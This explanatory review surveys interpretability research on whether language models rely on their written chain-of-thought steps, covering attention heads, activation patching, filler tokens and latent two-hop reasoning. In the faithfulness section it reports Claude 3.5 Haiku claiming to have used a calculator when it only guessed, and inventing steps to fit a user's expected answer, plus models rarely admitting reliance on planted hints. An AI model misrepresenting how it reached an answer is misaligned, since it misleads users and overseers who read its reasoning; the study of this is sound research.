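| Max is bright. | Combining two statements | Question and the model's own steps |

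An ordinary induction head would get the third sentence wrong because it would copy "lempus", the word that followed the earlier "Max is a". To write "tumpus", the model has to use the link between the two categories.

Dutta and colleagues propose that heads in the first half of the model move information between related names, and that later heads match on this information. As evidence, they trained a probe to predict from two names' activations whether the prompt links them, denies a link or does neither. It was most accurate between layers 10 and 15, even on names absent from its training data. A linear probe failed, so the information is present only in a nonlinear form. The first probe's accuracy also doesn't show that later heads use the information.

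The researchers found that the heads they ranked as important for combining statements were enough for every part of the solution. They had expected separate circuits for choosing, copying and combining. Depending on the part, they could replace the outputs of 475 to 663 of the model's 1,024 heads with averages and still keep 88 to 100% of the answers the full model got right. The different kinds of step therefore share many heads. But at least 361 heads remained active each time, so the experiment did not isolate a small circuit for any kind of step.

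Dutta and colleagues also found a change around layer 16, halfway through the model. They converted each head's output directly into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether the top-scoring token followed the current token anywhere in the prompt. This was much more common in the second half of the model, which also contained all the heads that wrote the answer. They interpret this as a shift from word associations learned in pretraining to associations found in the context.

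That interpretation may be too strong. Early heads write information for later layers to use, and this information need not resemble a next-token prediction. The probe's success before layer 16 suggests that the first half of the model already contains information about the context. The change may therefore be partly a shift from preparing information to turning it into words.

To find the sources in the table, the researchers started from the heads that wrote the answer and traced attention back through earlier layers. They found several pathways running in parallel. Some heads, mostly in the first half of the model, read the right name from the worked examples, where it had a different role. Such heads became less common as the solution progressed.

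The results fit the copying account in one important respect, because pathways from the model's own text appear in the sentences that combine earlier conclusions. Dutta and colleagues consider this strong evidence that models use their written steps. However, they traced these pathways using attention and vocabulary scores and did not block them. If they had, the model might still have reached the same conclusions through the pathways from the question.

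### Transferring activations to a direct answer

Activation patching can test whether attention heads carry useful information from a written solution to the answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, used this method on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 32 simple maths word problems. Each prompt included one example problem, with either a step-by-step solution or only the answer. In both cases, the model gave its result after the phrase "The answer is".

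The researchers saved every head's output at each token of the written solution, then inserted these outputs, one at a time, into the run without steps, at the point where the model was about to answer. Ordinary patching replaces an activation with one from the matching position, whereas this method can use one from anywhere in the solution.

They measured the difference between the two runs' predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and about 0.69 for predictions that don't overlap. Patching a single head had little effect. To patch several heads at once, the researchers grouped the solution's tokens by part of speech, such as nouns and numbers, and chose the three most effective heads for each group. Patching all the chosen heads, usually around a dozen, reduced the average divergence from 0.39 to 0.24. The results varied widely, with a final divergence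 of about 0.002 on one problem and 0.63 on others.

Activations from near the end of a solution may already contain its answer, so patching them in could just supply that answer. Dura and colleagues controlled for this by also using activations from a different problem. The effect was weaker but remained, so the patches carried something besides a specific problem's answer. That need not be reasoning, since a patch that only made numbers more likely could also reduce the divergence. Random vectors did not produce the improvement.

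Dura and colleagues chose and tested the heads on the same problems, so selection alone would probably produce some improvement. They also picked the best heads for the random vectors, which partly controls for this. But they tried only one random vector per head, so the control had less chance of a lucky match.

They then zeroed the selected heads' outputs to test whether the model needed them:

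| Heads removed | Accuracy with steps | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy on bare equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected by patching from the solution | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected by patching random vectors | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Chosen at random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Most of the fall to zero also occurred with heads selected using meaningless vectors, and the gap between 0% and 12.5% is only four of 32 problems. The method seems to find heads that the model is generally sensitive to, and the drop on bare equations shows that these heads are not specific to written reasoning. The errors included missing answer phrases, corrupted numbers and confusion between the worked example and the new problem. Such confusion would be expected if some of the heads help the model copy from the right place.

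Dura and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to larger models or other tasks, and that grouping tokens differently could select different heads. The most useful finding is probably that single heads had so little effect. This is consistent with the parallel pathways in Llama 2, and it means that studying one head at a time could miss most of what a written solution contributes.

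### Heads that appear in post-training

Models trained to reason write much longer traces than these, with checks and changes of plan. Park, Jeong and Kang (*Thinking Sparks!*, 2025) looked for heads that become important during post-training, the training that follows pretraining. They estimated how much each connection in a model contributes to the model's predictions, kept the strongest ones as a circuit, and compared the circuits from before and after post-training. They call a head emergent if it appears only in the circuit from after post-training.

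How attention heads joined the circuit depended on the training method. Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on written solutions added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem, added fewer heads, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

To test whether the emergent heads matter, the researchers zeroed about five to ten of them in two Qwen models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. These are the results on two mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC:

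| Heads removed | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Emergent heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads only in the circuit before post-training | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| Heads from a circuit for trivia questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

AIME has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. The larger model solved four more problems without its emergent heads. In the smaller model, removing the trivia heads did far more harm than removing the emergent ones. Removing about ten emergent heads from the model fine-tuned on written solutions sharply reduced its scores, often to near zero. But overall, the ablations don't establish that emergent heads are specifically responsible for reasoning.

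The way Park and colleagues found the heads adds to this doubt. They built each circuit from the contrast between two openings, such as a reasoning model's "Okay, so I have this problem" and the base model's "To determine", so the circuit may include heads that deal with the style of the opening. A head can also count as emergent because its connections moved from just below the cutoff to just above it, even if its function did not change.

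Users can switch Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on or off, which allows a closer comparison. Park and colleagues found no heads active only with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the circuit contained many additional heads. Removing some of these raised the AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered the AMC score from 67.4% to 61.4%. At least in this model, long reasoning seems to use heads that are also used for direct answers.

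In *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divided a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces into steps and labelled a step "non-linear" if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Probes on some attention heads distinguished these steps from ordinary ones with over 85% accuracy. The researchers then took the 7% of heads with the most accurate probes and added or subtracted each head's average output on non-linear steps.

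This intervention changed how much the model checked and backtracked. In one example, a 17-step solution shrank to 12 steps or grew to 45, and the final answer was correct each time. The same intervention on the 7% of heads with the least accurate probes hardly changed the number of steps. The heads targeted first can therefore influence how a solution proceeds, which is a different role from copying its contents.

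### Receiver heads and thought anchors

In a long reasoning trace, some sentences influence the rest far more than others. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) studied 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. To measure a sentence's importance, the researchers had the model continue the solution 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that it wrote a new sentence in that place. They then compared the final answers from the first set with those from the continuations in the second set whose new sentence had a different meaning.

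The most influential sentences in a chain of thought, called thought anchors, typically stated a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier result. Calculations had less influence, partly because an earlier plan often made them inevitable.

One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, overlooking a leading zero. It then proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. The sentence proposing the conversion was the most important in the trace, although it contained no calculation.

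The researchers suspected that certain attention heads keep returning to such sentences. For each head, they calculated the average attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They then measured how unevenly the head distributed this attention, using the kurtosis:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{a_i-\bar a}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $a_i$ is the attention to sentence $i$, $\bar a$ is the average over all $n$ sentences, and $s$ is the standard deviation. If one of ten sentences gets 0.11 and the others get 0.01 each, the kurtosis is about 8.1. If five get 0.01 each and five get 0.03 each, it is 1. Heads with high kurtosis concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences and are called receiver heads.

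Heads that scored highly on half of the problems also tended to score highly on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67. Receiver heads attended most to sentences about planning, doubt and checking, and little to calculations. Sentences that receiver heads attended to more also tended to influence later sentences more, but this correlation was only 0.22.

For the ablation, Bogdan and colleagues used 32 problems with 16 attempts each. They compared receiver heads with other heads from the same layers:

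| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind had no significant effect. At 512 heads, the difference between the two groups was significant, so receiver heads seem somewhat more important than others. But 512 is over a quarter of the model's heads, and removing that many control heads also caused a large drop.

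Llama 2 70B, by contrast, lost nearly all its accuracy on GSM8K when Song and colleagues removed 5% of its heads. The two studies used different models and selected heads differently, but solution length may also matter. One wrong number can ruin a short solution, but Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a model that writes thousands of tokens has more chances to detect and correct a mistake.

Receiver heads mostly attend to sentences that set the direction of the solution. This doesn't fit a simple version of the copying account, in which the most important heads fetch numerical results. But the method used to select receiver heads would miss most heads that fetch results. A head that copied a different number at each step would spread its attention over many sentences and have a low kurtosis. The method also ignores attention between sentences fewer than four places apart, and models often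 reuse a result almost immediately.

Another experiment in the same study further supports copying. The researchers blocked all heads' attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. In the hexadecimal problem, blocking the sentence where the model arrived at 419,430 markedly changed its predictions in two later sentences, one where it began to recheck the conversion and one where it confirmed it. Those sentences therefore depended on the written result. Because the intervention affected every head, it doesn't show whether induction heads were responsible. One could test this by finding the heads that attend to an earlier 419,430 whenever the model is about to write the number again, and blocking only those.

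## Whether the written steps carry the reasoning

A model can attend to an earlier step without needing it for the answer, because it may reach the same answer by a route that bypasses the text, such as the parallel pathways in Llama 2. There are two explanations for why chain of thought helps, and they differ on how much the text matters. In the content explanation, the model uses the facts, intermediate results and decisions about what to do next that are written in the steps. In the computation explanation, the steps help mainly because each extra token gives the model more activations to compute with before it answers.

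A step is load-bearing if the final answer causally depends on it. A decorative step could say something else and the answer would stay the same. The two explanations predict different results when researchers interfere with the steps:

| Change to the steps | If content matters | If extra computation matters |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Alter a result | The answer follows the error | Little changes |
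| Pad them with empty words | Little changes | Accuracy rises |
| Replace them with filler of the same length | The gain disappears | The gain remains |

Deleting the steps is the easiest experiment to run, but it can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both can be partly right. Filler tokens, such as dots or a count from 1 to 300, give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel but no extra serial depth, whereas a written result adds both.

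### Longer solutions with the same reasoning

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tested the effect of solution length in 25 models. They sampled many solutions to each problem and paired a short one with another that followed the same plan but was at least 1.5 times as long. A separate language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers masked.

The pairing matters because models tend to write more when an attempt is going badly. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, longer solutions were correct less often (a correlation of −0.25), but this relationship disappeared when the plan was held constant.

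On MATH-500, a benchmark of maths problems, the longer solution in a pair was no better than the shorter one for 13 independently trained reasoning models (a difference of −0.5 percentage points), but it was 1.9 points better for five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. On the easier GSM8K problems, longer solutions were better for some models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points for Mistral 7B. Where length helped, the extra text tended to contain checks. Restating or elaborating was no more common in the longer solutions that beat their shorter partners than in those that lost.

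Both solutions in each pair already contained a complete plan, so this experiment measures the effect of adding words to a full solution, not the contribution of the first few steps.

Wang and Reid also had models rewrite solutions in a short and a long form with the same calculations, then masked the numbers and asked a model for the answer. The long form typically helped by 1 to 4 points, and by about three times as much under harsher masking. Without its numbers, a long solution still explains which quantities to combine, while a short one is little more than placeholders. The useful content of a step therefore includes more than its result.

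In a related experiment, padding short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points across six models. Solutions of similar length with real reasoning beat the padded ones by 2 to 25 points. Length alone therefore explains little of the gain for these models.

### Altering a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a correct solution, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. In the cafeteria problem, for example, they might change 23 − 20 = 3 to 23 − 20 = 7. If the model adds the 6 new apples to 7 and answers 13, the error has propagated. The model could also correct the mistake explicitly, or use 3 without mentioning the change and answer 9.

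These results are for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, from 21,238 continuations. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Silently bypassed the error | Corrected it openly | Propagated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
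| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between silent and open recovery is unreliable because it changed drastically with the instructions Jia and Mu gave the model that classified the continuations. The last column did not depend on those instructions.

The benchmarks differ in the type of error inserted as well as in difficulty. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers or operators, while on the other two they inserted false claims in words. When they also inserted false claims into GSM8K solutions, only 6.5% of the errors propagated, compared with 64.5% when they changed numbers in a hard arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. Among MMLU subjects, which share a format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

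Jia and Mu conclude that models come to rely on their written steps as a task approaches the limit of their ability. In their statistical analysis, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation. But the type of error can also matter a lot, since false claims in words propagated in only 18.6% of cases on the hard arithmetic task. The gap between benchmarks also narrowed when human annotators checked a random sample. They found that errors had propagated in 0% of cases on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard. With automatic labels, the figure for BIG-Bench Hard was 44%.

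The benchmarks ranked in the same order for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with error propagation rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model propagated far fewer errors (5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%), which suggests that training on long reasoning traces makes a model more likely to recover from a bad step.

The experiment doesn't show that the GSM8K steps are decorative. The model kept writing after the altered step, so it could recalculate the right number in the text and then rely on that. The answer didn't depend on the altered step, but it may have depended on later ones. The results on hard tasks have a different problem. Jia and Mu kept only solutions that were originally correct, and on hard multiple-choice questions some of those were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

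### Steps fitted to a known answer

Altering a written step tests whether the answer depends on the text. Faithfulness is a separate property. A step is faithful if it describes the computation that produced it, and researchers have to look inside the model to check this.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did so for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with circuit tracing. This method breaks activations down into more interpretable features and maps how those features influence one another and the output. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the work, describes cases in which the written steps did and did not match the traced computation:

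- On a simpler problem, they matched.
- On a harder problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, but the trace showed only a guess.
- When the user supplied an expected answer to the harder problem and asked for a check, the model worked backwards from that answer to steps that would lead to it.

Suppose a model works backwards from the answer the user expects, which is 4, and the last step multiplies by 5. The step before must then give 0.8, whatever the correct calculation would give. A reader who sees 0.8 × 5 = 4 may assume the model got 0.8 from that calculation.

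The written 0.8 could still affect the answer, since changing it to 0.6 might lead the model to answer 3. A step can therefore determine the answer while misrepresenting its own origin. The traces are detailed evidence that this happens, but a handful of cases can't show how often. Jia and Mu cite a broader study in which reasoning models reported their reliance on a planted hint less than 20% of the time.

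### Filler tokens

Adding filler is the most direct test of the computation explanation, and for several years the results were negative. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) summarises 2023 work in which filler did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it in long contexts. In 2024, Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only if their training also included worked steps that the model could carry out in parallel.

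More recent models benefit from filler tokens without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer maths problems immediately, with or without a counting sequence between the problem and the answer. The sequence went up to 300 for competition problems and 100 for arithmetic.

| Model | Competition problems, no filler | With filler | Arithmetic, no filler | With filler |
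|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.5% | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% | 12.9% | 8.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 15.8% | 14.3% |

Repeating the problem several times helped about as much as counting, and often more in weaker models. Filler can also lower accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 53% to 32%.

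Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 recent models and found gains of up to 13 points from filler, depending on the model, the task and the kind of filler. One control complicates the computation explanation. On multiplication problems without worked examples, they prevented the filler positions in a Qwen3 model from attending to the question, and the gain remained, so it can't have come from computation on the problem at those positions. They suggest that the filler may have helped by changing the positions of later tokens or how the model spread its attention.

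### Following a computation across the dots

In other tasks, the filler positions do hold part of the computation. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Both gained from filler on several kinds of question:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
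| Give a letter of a name the model must first recall | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

The researchers read the computation with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into scores over the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. When DeepSeek V3 is asked for the atomic number of tungsten (74) plus that of carbon (6), 74 tends to be readable at the early dots and 6 at later ones. The sum, 80, appears in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got such questions wrong, both facts were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

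The attention pattern matched this. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 put up to 15.8% of its attention on the question, peaking at layer 40. With filler, it put 3 to 4% on the question and 13 to 18% on the filler, which attended to the question.

To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues transplanted the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one prompt into another. In one test, the two prompts asked the model to add the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the transplant typically raised the source prompt's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, and it made that answer the model's top choice in 13% of cases. In the task with two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where one fact was readable had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler positions.

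This is strong evidence that the filler positions carried intermediate results. However, outright switches were rare, probably because the answer position can still attend directly to the original question.

The system of equations, the task that gained most from filler in DeepSeek V3, is a chain in which each value depends on the one before. This gain can fit with filler adding no serial depth, because the chain is short and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. With filler, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers one task, but it fits the idea that filler gives a model more room to run the same short computation.

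### Two facts in a single pass

Answering a question such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two hops. The model must first identify the performer, John Lennon, who is called the bridge entity, and then recall that his spouse was Yoko Ono. A model that answers without writing "John Lennon" has to make both hops in one forward pass, which is called latent two-hop reasoning.

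In 2024, Biran and colleagues proposed that models often fail because they make the first hop too late. For example, a model might identify Lennon at layer 20, after the layers that could look up his spouse, which are around layer 10. They tested this by copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones. According to Brauer and colleagues, this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

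The account assumes that models resolve hops in order from layer to layer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, examined this order on questions with up to four hops. They inserted activations into a separate prompt and checked which entities the model then named. These are the average earliest layers at which an entity was readable in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on questions it answered correctly:

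| Hops | First bridge entity, at the question's subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, as expected. On four-hop questions, the answer is readable before the first bridge entity, so the model can't have derived it by resolving the hops in sequence. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them. The early signal may be only a guess based on the wording of the question, and these averages don't show that the model relied on it. The finding is evidence against a strict order for longer chains, but it does little to weaken Biran and colleagues' account of two-hop questions.

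### Facts that a model has not used together

A model can answer questions about real people from memory, because the training text may link "Imagine" directly to Yoko Ono. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question, so that the models could learn to combine the facts. The test used 243 other pairs.

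All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The order of the layers that store the facts can't fully explain this failure. If facts were stored in random layers, about half the pairs would still be in the right order, with the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues also forced the facts into this order, and performance hardly improved.

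They suspect a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity, Hay. The model learns from "Russ is married to Hay" to produce a representation that makes "Hay" the next token, and it learns from "Hay was born in Showing" to look up a city when it reads "Hay". Nothing in this training makes the two representations compatible.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar problem in eight-layer transformers they trained from scratch on symbols. The models learned every fact individually and were also trained on two-hop questions built from some of the facts. They could answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had been the second hop in a training question, even if its first fact had not been part of any two-hop question. They always failed if the second fact had appeared in training only on its own.

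Zhang and colleagues explain this by what each layer learns. When a fact appears alone, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, which they have not learned to do for that fact. Running the same four layers twice makes the lookup available on the second pass, which substantially improved results on the questions that had failed.

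This may also explain why Balesni and colleagues got better results when only one fact was invented. They taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, and asked who created that language. Accuracy without written steps was about 20% on average, clearly above chance. The real fact was always the second hop, and facts about Scala probably appear in many combinations in ordinary text. Neither paper tested this explanation.

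Putting both facts in the prompt also raised Llama 3's accuracy above chance, presumably because attention can then retrieve them from the prompt, with no lookup in the weights. Models are slow to learn even this. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more of ordinary text. The test gave the birth years of three people and, for three more, only the name of someone in the first group who shared their birth year. It then asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The best transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

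The same models were nearly perfect when the prompt stated the year directly. Depth is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Sanford and colleagues' six-layer models could make 16 hops after training on that task. Ordinary text seems to provide too little training in making such hops. The Llama 3 models' training data contained roughly 15 times as much text, which may help explain their better results, although the two tests also differ.

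Larger models do much better on real facts. When asked for a letter of a name it had to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana, DeepSeek V3 was right 61% of the time without filler. Brauer and colleagues also cite a test in which counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Some of this success may come from shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Haiku had both two-hop circuits and circuits that skipped the bridge entity.

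Most of these results are compatible. A large model can often combine facts that appeared in many contexts during training, but fine-tuning on isolated facts does not make them usable as second hops. The experiments can't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because the larger models were also trained on more data.

### Reasoning in continuous vectors

Some models reason in continuous vectors instead of words. Such a model feeds each vector back in as its next input, which adds serial depth without reducing each result to a single token. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that uses written steps to train a model to produce a few such vectors instead. Their main model was tiny, with three layers of two attention heads each.

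The researchers used the multiply-and-add-1 task of Cabannes and colleagues, here modulo 50, and counted each update as a hop. The inputs 3, 4 and 5 give 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and then 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, or 16 modulo 50. The researchers could read the intermediate state, 13 in this example, from the vectors. When they corrupted the second input, restoring the activations at the first vector recovered about 80% of the answers. The last input reached the answer position by a separate, direct route.

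With three hops, the model formed both intermediate states. From four hops onwards, usually only the last one or two were readable. Liang and Pan attribute this to the arithmetic, in which some steps erase earlier information, so a model can often do well from the last few inputs. For example, multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives 20 whether the previous state was 7 or 12. With a prime modulus, where multiplying by any number except zero erases nothing, accuracy fell and the intermediate states became weak or disappeared.

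The model therefore did not use its extra serial depth for every step, even though it had learned from complete written solutions. It is unclear whether larger models that reason in vectors behave the same way.

### How much of the gain each explanation covers

In Greenblatt's results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% on the competition problems when it had to answer immediately, 51.0% after counting to 300, and 90.6% with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. For this model, filler therefore produced roughly an eighth of the improvement that written reasoning did. Counting further did not close the gap, with scores of 51.5% after counting to 1,000 and 50.2% after counting to 3,000.

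The share is probably higher for tasks that fit within the model's layers but need more room, such as DeepSeek V3's short systems of equations. It is close to zero for many smaller or older models. Even an eighth may be too high for computation on the problem itself, given the multiplication result of Baherwani and colleagues.

The experiments rule out extra tokens without content as the main source of the gain. The remaining gain depends on the content of the steps, but computation may still contribute to it, since a written result also adds serial depth. The experiments don't separate these two effects.

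The content of the written steps should matter most on problems too long for a model to solve in a single pass. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimated this limit from 43 benchmarks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. The limit has doubled roughly every year since 2019. With written reasoning, the equivalent figure for software tasks doubled about every six months, and Ward and colleagues attribute most progress since GPT-4 to reasoning in text. A current model may need no steps at all on a problem like the cafeteria's apples, so a correct answer there is weak evidence of whether the model relied on the steps it wrote.
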